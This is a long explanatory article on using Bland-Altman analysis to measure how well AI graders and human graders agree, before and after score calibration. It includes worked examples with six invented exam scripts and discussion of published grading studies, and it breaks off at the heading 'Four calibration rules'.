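# Bland-Altman analysis of agreement between AI and human graders: reading the mean difference and limits of agreement after calibration

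## What is being compared when an AI and a human grade the same work?

Bland-Altman analysis is a statistical method for judging how closely two ways of measuring the same thing agree. For each item, it subtracts one measurement from the other. The average of these differences shows whether one method tends to give higher values, and their spread shows how far apart the two are likely to be on a single item. The method comes from medicine. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) demonstrated it on two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Researchers now use it to compare human graders with an AI grader, a program that gives a piece of work a numerical score. Today that program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

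Suppose a teacher gives an exam script 12 marks out of 20 and an AI grader gives it 16. The difference, AI minus human, is +4, with the plus sign showing that the AI was more generous. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the score is for. Four marks may not matter much to a student who wants a rough opinion on a practice essay, but they matter a great deal if the pass mark is 14. For their breathing meters, Bland and Altman reasoned that a gap of 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's treatment, while a gap of 100 would probably rule out swapping one meter for the other. They called the acceptable gap a question of judgment, ideally settled in advance. In grading, the largest difference that would be acceptable for the intended use is called the tolerance. It is fixed before anyone sees the data, and no statistic can supply it.

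Studies have compared AI and human grading on both exams and assignments. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a human and Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code each marked 20 university students' handwritten exams on a 20-point scale. Their scores differed by 0.85 marks on average, regardless of which was higher. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, compared ChatGPT-4o's grades with the official grades of 1,016 students in Finland's national matriculation examination. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three language models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities.

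Automated essay scoring is older than language models. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes it as well established in the GRE and TOEFL, two international admissions tests. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a qualification it regulates. It updated its policy paper on AI (Ofqual, 2024) in July 2026, but described its regulatory approach as unchanged in a notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. AI may still help check human markers, a use Williamson considers promising, but someone has to decide how large a discrepancy between the AI's mark and the human's should send a script to a second human.

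The same problem turns up in tests of AI systems. An evaluator puts open-ended questions to one model, and a second model, often called an autograder, scores the answers. Evaluators use autograders because expert grading is slow and expensive, which *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) identifies as one of the main bottlenecks in evaluating language models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) calls automatically graded evaluations "increasingly central" to how organisations measure what AI can do. But *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) notes that autograders have shown mixed reliability and may have systematic biases. If an autograder is too generous, the model under test will look more capable than human graders would have judged it.

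### The scale and the human score

One has to know the score scale, the set of scores a grader may give, before subtracting one grade from another. A one-mark difference is 5% of a 20-mark scale but 1% of a 100-mark scale. The nominal range can also mislead. The universities in the study by Corsi and colleagues mark from 0 to 100 but permit only certain fixed points, 17 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 32 at Manchester Metropolitan, so some small differences cannot occur. The choice of scale may also affect how well the graders agree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a panel of 12 people with a panel of six language models on three numerical scales and found that, in most cases, people and models agreed most strongly on the scale from 0 to 5.

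It also matters whether the human reference, the score with which the AI score is compared, comes from one grader or is the average of several. Corsi and colleagues had a single mark per assignment, from each university's normal marking process. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, had two instructors independently score 930 written answers from 0 to 15 and averaged their scores. They describe that average as "a pragmatic reference rather than a gold-standard label".

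### Six scripts, marked twice

The statistics that follow are simple enough to check by hand. Here are six invented scripts, each marked out of 20 by a human and an AI. Script C is from the opening example.

| Script | Human | AI | Difference (AI − human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| C | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| F | 16 | 17 | +1 |
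| Mean | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The six differences add up to 6, so their average, called the mean difference or bias, is +1. This means the AI gives one mark more than the human on average. Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 10, so the mean absolute error is 1.67 marks. The 0.85 marks in the Claude Code study is the same statistic. Positive and negative differences cancel out in the mean difference but not in the mean absolute error, so a grader that is 5 marks too high on half the scripts and 5 too low on the other half has a mean difference of zero and a mean absolute error of 5.

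The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Subtracting the mean of 1 from each difference leaves 1, 0, 3, −1, −3 and 0, and the squares of these add up to 20. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of scripts, compensates for calculating the mean from the same six differences. The result is 4, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 2 marks. A Bland-Altman analysis combines the mean difference and this standard deviation into the limits of agreement, a range expected to contain about 95% of the differences.

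Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, instead measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). To calculate it, we multiply each human score's distance from the human mean by the matching AI score's distance from the AI mean. For script A, this gives −4 × −3 = 12, and the six products add up to 30. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. Both sums are 40 here, so the divisor is 40 and r is 30/40 = 0.75.

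r does not measure the height or slope of the line. Adding 3 marks to every AI score in the table leaves r at 0.75 but raises the mean difference from 1 to 4. Bland and Altman gave the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double thickness of fat. The correlation between the full readings and half of those readings is 1.0, even though one is always twice the other. Two methods agree perfectly only when every point lies on the line of equality, where both give the same number.

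The correlation coefficient also depends on how varied the sample is. For everyone measured with the two breathing meters, r was 0.94. It was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those with readings above. Bland and Altman pointed out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than they do overall.

The last tool is the least-squares regression line, the straight line that best predicts one score from the other. "Best" means that the squared prediction errors add up to the smallest possible total. To predict the human score from the AI score, divide the 30 from the correlation by the AI scores' sum of squared distances, 40. That gives a slope of 0.75. The line has to pass through the two means, 13 for the AI and 12 for the human, and this fixes the rest:

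predicted human score = 2.25 + 0.75 × AI score

For script C, where the AI gave 16, the line predicts a human score of 14.25. The human actually gave 12.

Predicting the AI score from the human score gives a different line, 4 + 0.75 × human score, which is not a rearrangement of the first equation. Kim and colleagues predicted human scores from AI scores because they wanted to correct the AI. Corsi and colleagues ran a regression the other way to describe how the models score weak and strong work. Because the two regressions run in opposite directions, their slopes are not comparable.

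### Three meanings of calibration

Papers on AI grading use the word "calibration" for at least three different activities, sometimes within a single study.

Grader calibration changes how the grader works before it scores the work. Human examiners have long done this, and Williamson describes the training and standardisation that bring markers into line with the mark scheme and the principal examiner. With a language model, it means revising the prompt (the instructions it receives) or the rubric (the list of criteria for each score). In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), a prompt for more liberal marking reduced the point error of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended from 14.70 to 11.79. The model's average correlation with the human scores on individual questions was almost unchanged, rising from 0.55 to 0.56.

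Such revisions do not always help. Corsi and colleagues told three models how often each grade normally occurs. Average error fell by nearly half a mark out of 100 for Claude and Gemini but did not change for GPT. They then added an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle of the scale, which did not improve any of the three models' grading.

Score calibration adjusts an AI grader's scores without changing the grader itself, using a rule fitted to work that humans have also scored. The simplest rule is a shift. The AI in the table scores one mark higher than the human on average, so the rule subtracts one mark from every AI score. A linear rule can also widen or narrow the spread of the scores. The regression line above is one such rule, and Kim and colleagues fitted a line of that form separately for each of three university courses. Corsi and colleagues tested a shift and a different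 linear rule, which gave the adjusted AI scores the same mean and spread as the human scores.

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's reported confidence matches its accuracy. A model that reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. Williamson warns that the confidence levels language models report are not always reliable. Corsi and colleagues collected these levels but dropped them from the analysis as uninformative.

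In a Bland-Altman analysis of AI grading, "agreement after calibration" refers to score calibration, which is the main subject from here on. Grader calibration also matters when a study used it, because a better prompt and a fitted rule can both bring scores closer together, and readers need to know which one caused the improvement. Confidence calibration is separate, because a grader could report its own uncertainty perfectly and still consistently score work one mark too high.

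### Why the test needs separate work

A fitted rule looks more accurate on the scripts used to fit it than it would on new ones. After adjustment with the regression line, the AI scores for the six scripts average exactly 12, the same as the human scores, so the mean difference is zero. This would happen with any six AI scores, even random ones, because a least-squares line always passes through the means. The slope also partly reflects chance features of these six scripts.

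Researchers divide the human-scored work into two sets. They fit the adjustment on the calibration set and evaluate it on the test set. Corsi and colleagues put 153 assignments (20%) in the calibration set and 608 (80%) in the test set. Kim and colleagues used 70% of the work in each course to fit the line, then applied it unchanged to the remaining 30% to test it.

The calibration and test sets must be kept separate for every choice, not only the final formula. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the prompt on each model and used the calibration set to choose among them. Picking the version that did best on the test set would have made the results look better than they were, as fitting a line to that set would. The two sets can still differ by chance. All five Cambridge assignments with third-class marks, the lowest passing class, were in the test set, so the Cambridge part of the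 calibration set had no work at that level.

### Two fallible methods

Bland and Altman used "calibration" in yet another sense, the laboratory one, and said their method was not meant for it. In this kind of calibration, someone measures known quantities with a new method and compares the results with the true values or with those of a highly accurate method. For example, if a shop scale shows 1.02 kilograms for a certified one-kilogram weight, the scale is wrong. Doctors often have no equivalent of the certified weight. They cannot directly measure the volume of blood a heart pumps without risk to the patient, so they compare a new indirect method with an established indirect one. Neither gives an unequivocally correct answer, so the difference between them does not show which one is wrong.

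Human grades mostly resemble the doctors' case, because no essay is certified as worth 14 marks. An exam board can declare the principal examiner's mark "definitive", but Williamson notes that this does not make the mark objectively correct, and that "agreement" is a more appropriate measure than "accuracy" where marking involves judgment. Human markers also differ among themselves. In research cited by Corsi and colleagues, correlations between first and second markers in compulsory psychology units at UK universities ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

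Multiple-choice questions are an exception because they have a right answer, so a grader that marks one wrongly has made an error. Dev and colleagues call expert human graders "the gold standard" for assessing quality, and on that view a difference of +4 is the AI's mistake. This may be nearly right for an answer marked against a detailed list of required facts. It is hard to defend for an essay, where it is safer to say that the AI and this particular human differ by 4 marks.

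Score calibration does not change that. It corrects the AI's marks against teachers' marks, as a laboratory corrects one instrument against another, but without the known values needed to make the corrected marks true. If the teachers in the calibration set all marked two marks too harshly, a well-fitted rule will tend to make the AI two marks too harsh as well, and the mean difference on the test set will be close to zero.

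## How are the mean difference and limits of agreement calculated and read?

A researcher can measure how far apart two scores are without knowing which is right. The arithmetic is simple, but interpreting the result takes more care because it depends on which score was subtracted from the other, how many scripts there were, and whether the differences follow a similar pattern across the scale.

### The calculation, step by step

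The tolerance is set before anyone sees the limits because, as *Understanding Bland Altman analysis* (2015) points out, the limits do not show whether they are acceptable. Someone who already knows that the AI and the human can differ by 4 marks may be tempted to call 4 marks tolerable. *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) suggests a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds until it reaches a consensus. Suppose a panel of examiners does this for the six invented scripts and settles on a tolerance of 3 marks out of 20.

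The researcher then works through six steps:

1. Pair the scores, so that every script has one AI score and one human reference.
2. Subtract the human reference from the AI score, and keep the sign.
3. Plot each script as a dot, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference on the vertical axis.
4. Calculate the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation of the differences, s.
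5. Draw three horizontal lines across the plot, at d, at d − 1.96s and at d + 1.96s.
6. Compare the two outer lines with the tolerance.

With n for the number of scripts, the formulas are:

d = (sum of the differences) ÷ n

s = √[ sum of (difference − d)² ÷ (n − 1) ]

limits of agreement = d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s

For the six scripts, d is 1 and s is 2, so the limits are 1 − 3.92 = −2.92 and 1 + 3.92 = +4.92. On a similar script, the AI's mark would probably be between about 3 marks below the human's and 5 above. The lower limit is just inside the examiners' tolerance of 3 marks, but the upper limit is well outside it, so the AI fails to meet the tolerance.

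The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Bland and Altman rounded it to 2 in their 1986 examples, and they acknowledged in *Agreed Statistics*, a 2012 retrospective, that they had switched between the two values over the years.

The same article describes how the limits can be used to estimate, from a score by one method, a range for the score the other method would have produced. Suppose a teacher has only the AI's mark for a new script, and it is 15. The difference is AI minus human, so the human mark equals the AI mark minus the difference. Subtracting the upper limit therefore gives the low end of the range, and subtracting the lower limit gives the high end. The human mark would probably lie between 15 − 4.92 and 15 + 2.92, or roughly 10 to 18, a range few teachers would find useful.

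The plot in step 3 helps check whether the calculation makes sense by showing whether the differences trend up or down, spread out, or include an extreme value. These patterns are harder to see in an ordinary scatter diagram of AI scores against human scores, because the dots crowd around the line of equality and the gaps look small. The horizontal axis shows the average of the two scores because it is the best available estimate of the script's level, and because plotting the difference against either score alone introduces an artificial slope. Bland and Altman recalled that this choice had caused more argument than anything else they had written.

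### A small bias with wide limits, and the reverse

The 1986 breathing-meter data came from 17 people, mostly Bland's colleagues and family. Each blew into a large meter and a smaller "mini" one, and Bland and Altman subtracted the mini meter's reading from the large meter's. The mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8. With 2 as the multiplier, the limits were:

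−2.1 − 77.6 = −79.7 litres per minute

−2.1 + 77.6 = +75.5 litres per minute

On average the two meters gave almost the same reading, and their correlation was 0.94. For a single person, though, they could differ by nearly 80 in either direction, far more than the harmless gap of 10. Bland and Altman judged these limits unacceptable for clinical use. Of the 17 differences, 16 fell between the limits, and the other was −81, from a person whose readings were 178 on the large meter and 259 on the mini meter.

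The direction of the limits is easy to reverse when describing them in words. Here, −80 means that the large meter read 80 lower, so the mini meter can read about 80 above the large one or 76 below it. Bland and Altman reverse this in their own description, which puts the mini meter up to 80 below and 76 above. The error hardly matters when the limits are almost symmetrical around zero. A generous AI grader's limits are not symmetrical around zero, so the same error would make the grader look harsh.

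Their second example compared an established monitor of blood oxygen levels with a new device that needed no blood sample. The new device read lower by 0.42 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true mean difference, was 0.13 to 0.70. This interval excludes zero, so the bias was probably real. But the limits of agreement were only −2.0 to +2.8 percentage points, so Bland and Altman were confident that doctors could use the new device in place of the old one.

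A test of whether the mean difference is zero does not show whether two methods agree well enough. The breathing meters' bias was indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of −22.0 to 17.8, while the oxygen device had a clear bias, so someone comparing only the mean differences might have preferred the meters. A bias of a tenth of a mark will be statistically significant with enough scripts, while a bias of two marks may not be if there are few scripts and the differences vary widely.

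### How far can the limits themselves be off?

The limits of agreement are estimates of the range where most individual differences fall, so another 17 people would have produced different limits. A confidence interval for each limit shows how precisely the study has estimated it. As the sample grows, these confidence intervals keep shrinking, while the limits themselves settle towards fixed values.

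The confidence interval needs a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. For the mean difference, the standard error is √(s²/n). A limit of agreement is less certain because it combines two estimates, d and 1.96s. The calculation for the upper limit runs as follows:

- The variance (the squared standard error) of d is s²/n.
- The variance of s is roughly s²/2n, if the differences follow a normal distribution.
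- Multiplying s by 1.96 multiplies its variance by 1.96², or 3.84, which gives 1.92s²/n.
- The errors in d and s are independent under a normal distribution, so the variances add up to 2.92s²/n.

The standard error of each limit is about √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of scripts. Bland and Altman rounded 2.92 to 3 in this formula. The result is roughly 1.7 times the standard error of the mean difference. The 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors to either side of the limit. The value of t, from a standard table, is 2.57 for 6 scripts and 2.12 for 17, and it approaches 1.96 in large samples.

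For the breathing meters, the standard error of each limit is √(3 × 38.8²/17) = 16.3. This gives an interval of −114.3 to −45.1 for the lower limit and 40.9 to 110.1 for the upper one. These intervals are wide, but Bland and Altman judged that the mini meter's discrepancies would be too large even if the true limits were at the inner ends, −45 and 41.

The limits are much less precise with the six scripts. The standard error is √(3 × 4/6) = 1.41 marks, and the upper limit of 4.9 has a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 8.6. The true limit could be well inside the 3-mark tolerance or nearly three times as large, so six scripts are too few to judge a grader, though they are enough to show the arithmetic.

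Published studies often leave out these confidence intervals. A review cited by Lu and colleagues found them in only 6% of 50 laboratory studies. Bland and Altman recalled that a *Lancet* editor who shortened their original paper cut the paragraph on confidence intervals and restored it only after Bland insisted it was important.

### Exact intervals

The formula above is an approximation for large samples. Carkeet (2015), in *Exact Parametric Confidence Intervals for Bland-Altman Limits of Agreement*, showed how to calculate exact intervals for a sample of any size, provided the differences follow a normal distribution. He reworked the breathing-meter data with 1.96 in place of 2, which puts the upper limit at 73.9:

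| Method | 95% confidence interval for the upper limit | Distance inward | Distance outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 39.8 to 108.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Exact | 48.9 to 120.0 | 25.0 | 46.1 |

The exact interval is lopsided because a small sample can underestimate the standard deviation by more than it is likely to overestimate it. With 17 people and an estimated standard deviation of 38.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 29 to 59, so the true value could be 20 higher than the estimate but is unlikely to be more than 10 lower. The approximate interval treats errors in both directions as equally likely, so it can make a small study look more reassuring than it is. Shieh (2018) also criticised symmetrical intervals of this kind in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*.

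To get the exact interval for the upper limit, a researcher looks up two coefficients for the sample size, multiplies each by s, and adds each product to the mean difference. For 17 pairs, Carkeet gives 1.3150 and 3.1483, so the interval runs from −2.1 + 1.3150 × 38.8 to −2.1 + 3.1483 × 38.8. With more than about 45 pairs, each end of the approximate interval is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the exact one.

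These coefficients treat one limit at a time, which suits an exam board concerned only that the AI might be too generous. Most users want to know whether 95% of differences fall between the two limits. Carkeet provides a separate table for this, which treats the limits as a pair, and he considers it appropriate in most situations. He also thinks an approximate interval is likely to be better than none.

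### Claude Code and a 20-mark exam

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, by Rayed AlGhamdi, applies Bland-Altman analysis to an AI grader's marks on computer graphics midterms, which students answered in a mixture of Arabic and English. Sixty students agreed to AI grading, and AlGhamdi compared the AI's marks with his own on every third paper, 20 in total. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.97.

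AlGhamdi calculated the differences as human minus AI and reported a mean of −0.68 marks, with limits of agreement from −2.01 to +0.66. Converting these to AI minus human reverses the signs and swaps the limits, giving a mean difference of +0.68 and limits from −0.66 to +2.01. So on most papers, the AI's total would fall between about two-thirds of a mark below the human's and two marks above it. AlGhamdi's discussion section correctly describes the AI as the more generous grader but reverses the range, putting the AI up to two marks below the human.

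The standard deviation can be recovered from the limits, which are 2 × 1.96 standard deviations apart:

s = (2.01 + 0.66) ÷ 3.92 = 0.68 marks

The study does not report a confidence interval for the upper limit, but we can calculate one from the standard deviation of the differences (0.68 marks) and the number of papers graded (20). The standard error is √(3 × 0.68²/20) = 0.26 marks, and t for 20 papers is 2.09, so the interval is 2.01 ± 0.55, or about 1.5 to 2.6 marks. Carkeet's exact method gives a slightly higher interval, roughly 1.6 to 2.7 marks.

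AlGhamdi notes that two marks on this exam are enough to move a student from one grade to another. If he had therefore set the tolerance at just under two marks, the upper limit would have exceeded it. With a tolerance of three marks, even the outer end of the exact interval would have fallen within it. Because the choice of tolerance can change whether the same data show acceptable agreement, researchers have to set it before they see the results.

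AlGhamdi taught the course, set the exam, did all the human grading and wrote the paper. He graded with the students' names hidden and before seeing any of the AI's marks, which guards against copying them. But the study's limits of agreement describe agreement with one teacher, whose marking scheme the AI was also using. They do not show how closely the AI would match another qualified grader.

Second, the published figures use revised marks. After both sets of grades were complete, AlGhamdi re-examined the questions on which the human and AI marks differed by half a mark or more. He changed 11 human marks and 7 AI marks in the 20-paper sample. Eight of the changes to human marks brought them into line with the AI's. Together, the changes reduced the mean difference from +1.13 to +0.68.

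Correcting misread answers helps give students fair grades, but it makes it harder to find out how closely two graders agree when working separately, because it removes some of their disagreement. On a separate sample of 15 papers in the same study, AlGhamdi changed no grades, and the AI was more generous by 1.18 marks in one run and 1.37 in another, much closer to the original +1.13 than to the corrected +0.68. A teacher using the same system without this review would probably see a bias of more than one mark. If the spread had been the same before the changes, the upper limit for the 20 papers would have been about 2.5 marks instead of 2.0.

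### How many scripts does a study need?

In *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, Bland bases the sample size on the width of the confidence interval around each limit. The interval extends about 1.96 × √(3/n) × s on either side of the limit, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the differences. That is about one standard deviation with 12 items, 0.34 with 100 and 0.24 with 200. Bland usually recommends 100. If s is 2 marks, the interval with 100 scripts extends about 0.7 marks on either side of each limit.

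In a study of score calibration, n is the number of scripts in the test set, because the limits are calculated from those scripts. With the 70/30 split that Kim and colleagues used, a researcher who wants 100 test scripts needs about 333 human-scored scripts in total.

Lu and colleagues object that Bland's approach does not account for how likely the study is to reach a useful conclusion. Under their stricter test, two methods agree only if the confidence intervals for both limits of agreement lie entirely inside the tolerance. Their formula gives the sample size needed for a chosen probability (the power) of passing this test when the methods do agree well enough. The researcher has to supply the expected mean and standard deviation of the differences, usually from a pilot study, as well as the tolerance.

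The required number depends heavily on how much room there is between the limits and the tolerance. These are the sample sizes from Lu and colleagues for 80% power:

| Tolerance, as a multiple of s | If the true mean difference is zero | If the true mean difference is 0.5s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 19,152 | cannot pass |
| 2.2 | 538 | cannot pass |
| 2.5 | 110 | 14,307 |
| 2.7 | 61 | 402 |
| 3.0 | 33 | 83 |

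If an AI has no bias and the differences between its marks and the human grader's have a standard deviation of 2 marks, its true limits of agreement are ±3.92 marks. With a tolerance of 6 marks, 33 scripts are enough to show reliably that the limits are within it. With a tolerance of 4 marks, this takes more than 19,000 scripts, because the limits are inside by only 0.08 marks. "Cannot pass" means that one of the true limits is outside the tolerance, so no sample size will help. A bias shifts both limits in the same direction, which brings one of them closer to the edge of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 6 marks, a mean difference of one mark raises the number of scripts needed from 33 to 83.

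The same method requires about 50 papers for a grader with AlGhamdi's published mean difference and spread, if the tolerance is 2.5 marks. His sample of 20 was large enough to detect the bias but too small to show that the limits of agreement lie within that tolerance.

### When one pair of limits is not enough

Lu and colleagues list three assumptions behind using one mean difference and one standard deviation to describe every script, weak or strong: the mean difference does not rise or fall with the level of the score, the spread of the differences is the same at every level, and the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. The plot is the main check on the first two, and a histogram of the differences helps check the third.

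The differences between paired scores should roughly follow a normal distribution, but the scores themselves need not. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between strong and weak work, and Bland and Altman argued that the remaining measurement error is likely to be close to normal. In their 2012 article they added that the fit need not be very close, and that a poor fit is unlikely to cause trouble if the mean and spread of the differences are steady. AlGhamdi tested his 20 differences for normality and found no clear departure from it, but a test on so few papers would detect only a strong departure. Grades also have a floor and a ceiling and tend to cluster on certain marks, so this assumption needs more attention in grading than in medicine.

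An uneven spread is a more serious problem. If graders differ by a mark or two on weak essays but by ten on strong ones, limits based on all the essays will be too wide for the weak ones and too narrow for the strong ones. Bland and Altman thought that ignoring complicated patterns would usually make the limits too wide, and so should not lead anyone to accept a poor method. That may be true of the sample as a whole, but the limits will still understate the disagreement for students whose essays fall where the graders differ most.

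One of three remedies is to take logarithms of both scores before subtracting, which works when the differences grow in proportion to the scores. Converting the limits back then gives ratios. In Bland and Altman's example, two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens had limits of 0.80 and 1.27, meaning that one measurement was usually between 20% below and 27% above the other. Logarithms suit grades less well, because a score of zero has no logarithm and a ratio is hard to interpret on a scale where 80 does not mean twice as good as 40.

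Bland and Altman added the other two remedies in a 1999 paper. When a few extreme values distort the standard deviation, the researcher can use percentiles instead, setting the limits at the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences. This method does not require a normal distribution, but it needs many scripts. With 200 scripts, about five differences lie beyond each limit, while with 20 the limits are roughly the smallest and largest differences.

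The remaining remedy lets the limits change with the score. MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, a page from the makers of a statistics program, describes how to do this with two regressions. The first predicts the difference from the average of the two scores, A, and gives the line b₀ + b₁A. The residuals are the gaps between the actual differences and this line. The second regression predicts the size of the residuals, ignoring their signs, and gives the line c₀ + c₁A. The limits at any level are then:

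b₀ + b₁A ± 2.46 × (c₀ + c₁A)

The multiplier is 2.46 instead of 1.96 because the second line predicts the average absolute residual, which is about 0.798 standard deviations when the residuals are normally distributed. Dividing 1.96 by 0.798 gives 2.46.

Suppose that, on a 100-mark scale, the mean difference follows 6 − 0.1A and the average absolute residual follows 1 + 0.05A, where A is the average of the AI and human marks. For work averaging 40, the mean difference is +2 and the limits are −5.4 and +9.4. For work averaging 80, the mean difference is −2 and the limits are −14.3 and +10.3. With a tolerance of 10 marks, this AI grader would be acceptable for the weaker work but not the stronger.

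## What does calibration change, and why does the correlation hardly move?

When an AI grader's limits of agreement fall outside the tolerance, a researcher can try calibrating its scores before rejecting it. Calibration can remove a consistent bias and correct scores that are too spread out or too bunched together, but it cannot make the AI better at telling which scripts the human would mark higher. The correlation coefficient r depends on that ability and not on bias or spread, so it stays almost the same whether the calibration works well or badly. The algebra behind this also gives the narrowest limits that a straight-line adjustment can produce.

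### Why a high correlation is not agreement

Many studies of AI grading rely on correlations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that compared language models with human essay graders. For 22 of these studies, they recorded a correlation because their preferred agreement statistic was not reported. They warn that correlations can be high even when the scores are far apart.

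The skinfold caliper and breathing meter examples showed that r is unaffected by offset and scale but depends on the range of the sample. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, reproduced the effects of offset and range in simulated data. They generated 100 true values and simulated two measurements of each by adding separate random errors. The correlation between the two sets was 0.86, and it stayed at 0.86 after they added 2.0 to every measurement in one set.

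The correlation r was only 0.60 for true values of 10 or less and 0.62 for those above 10, although the random errors came from the same distribution throughout. If every script deserved the same mark, r could be zero even when the two graders never differed by more than half a mark.

Researchers often include more very weak and very strong cases than they would normally meet, to check a method over its full range. This is sensible, but it inflates r. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 300 pieces of AI behaviour and found correlations from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The researchers had chosen the 300 to cover low, middle and high scores, and they caution that the wider range improved their agreement figures.

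A statistically significant r shows that two sets of scores are related, not that they agree. Bland and Altman remarked that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were not related. Two methods can also disagree widely when r is high. In Bland and Altman's example, two methods of estimating the age of newborn babies, counted in weeks of pregnancy, had a correlation of 0.85, yet when one method gave 35 weeks, the other gave anything from 34 to 39.5.

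### Why a straight-line rule leaves r unchanged

A linear calibration rule replaces each AI score, A, with a + bA, where a and b are fixed numbers and b is positive. Its effect on the correlation, r, depends on how it changes the scores' distances from their means, because r equals the sum of the products of the paired AI and human distances, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances.

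- Adding a moves every AI score and the AI mean by the same amount, so the distances do not change.
- Multiplying by b makes every AI distance b times as large.
- The sum of products, on the top of the fraction, therefore becomes b times as large.
- The AI's sum of squares becomes b² times as large, and its square root, on the bottom, becomes b times as large.
- The two b's cancel, so r stays the same.

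For the six invented scripts, the regression line 2.25 + 0.75 × AI score turns the AI's marks into 9.75, 10.5, 14.25, 11.25, 11.25 and 15. Their correlation with the human marks is still 0.75.

Rank correlations are even harder to change. Spearman's coefficient is r calculated from the scripts' ranks instead of their scores, and Kendall's is based on how often two graders put a pair of scripts in the same order. Any strictly increasing calibration rule, even a curved one, leaves both unchanged because it keeps the scripts in the same order.

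In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 calibration methods on five datasets of AI-generated text, which people and language models had scored from 1 to 5. Most of the methods significantly reduced the error, but the median Spearman correlation was 0.494 and the median Kendall correlation was 0.450 both before and after calibration. They point out that a calibration rule cannot reorder the items if its output never falls as the original score rises. Such a rule can still give two different scores the same value, and these new ties may change a rank correlation slightly.

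A correlation reported after calibration is therefore not evidence that the calibration worked. The best linear rule and a rule that adds 50 marks to every script produce the same r. Small changes in r usually come from rounding, cutting off scores at the ends of the scale, or using a curved rule. Fitting separate rules to separate groups can also change r. Kim and colleagues fitted one line per university course, which could not change r within any course but could change it for all three courses combined, because the lines shift the courses relative to one another.

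### Splitting the disagreement in two

The limits of agreement depend on the standard deviation of the differences, s. We can calculate s from the standard deviation of the AI's scores (s_A), that of the human scores (s_H), and the correlation between them (r).

For each script, the difference minus the mean difference equals the AI score's distance from the AI mean minus the human score's distance from the human mean. Squaring this gives the square of each distance, minus twice their product. Adding up over all the scripts and dividing by n − 1 turns the squares into s_A² and s_H². By the definition of r, it turns the products into r·s_A·s_H. The result is:

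s² = s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H

For the six scripts, both standard deviations are 2.83, so their squares are 8. The formula gives s² = 8 + 8 − 2 × 0.75 × 8 = 4, so s is 2 marks, as before.

This formula also explains why r is higher when the work varies more in quality. Suppose the two graders' marks have equal standard deviations within each of three classes, and s is always 2 marks. If the standard deviation is 2 marks in the first class, 2.83 in the second and 5 in the third, r is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.92 respectively. The limits of agreement are ±3.92 marks around the mean difference in all three classes, so a student's mark is equally uncertain in each.

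Adding and subtracting r²·s_H² lets us rearrange the formula into two parts:

s² = (s_A − r·s_H)² + s_H²(1 − r²)

The first part measures the mismatch in spread. A linear rule multiplies s_A by b, so the right b makes this part zero. The second part depends only on r and the human scores, and a linear rule can change neither. For the six scripts, the two parts are 0.5 and 3.5, so seven-eighths of the variance of the differences would remain after even the best linear rule.

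No rule that uses only the AI's score could remove all of that remainder. The AI gave 12 marks to both script D and script E, while the human gave them 12 and 14. Such a rule has to give both scripts the same adjusted mark, so it cannot match both human marks. Matching both would require the AI to grade the scripts differently before calibration, which might take a better prompt or a better model.

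The first part disappears when s_A equals r·s_H, rather than when the AI's scores are as spread out as the human's, because an unusually high AI score is partly due to excellent work and partly due to chance. The best guess at the human score is therefore closer to the average, and more so when r is low.

The correlation r is a poor guide to how well the raw scores agree, but together with s_H it shows how much agreement a linear rule could achieve.

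### Four calibration rules

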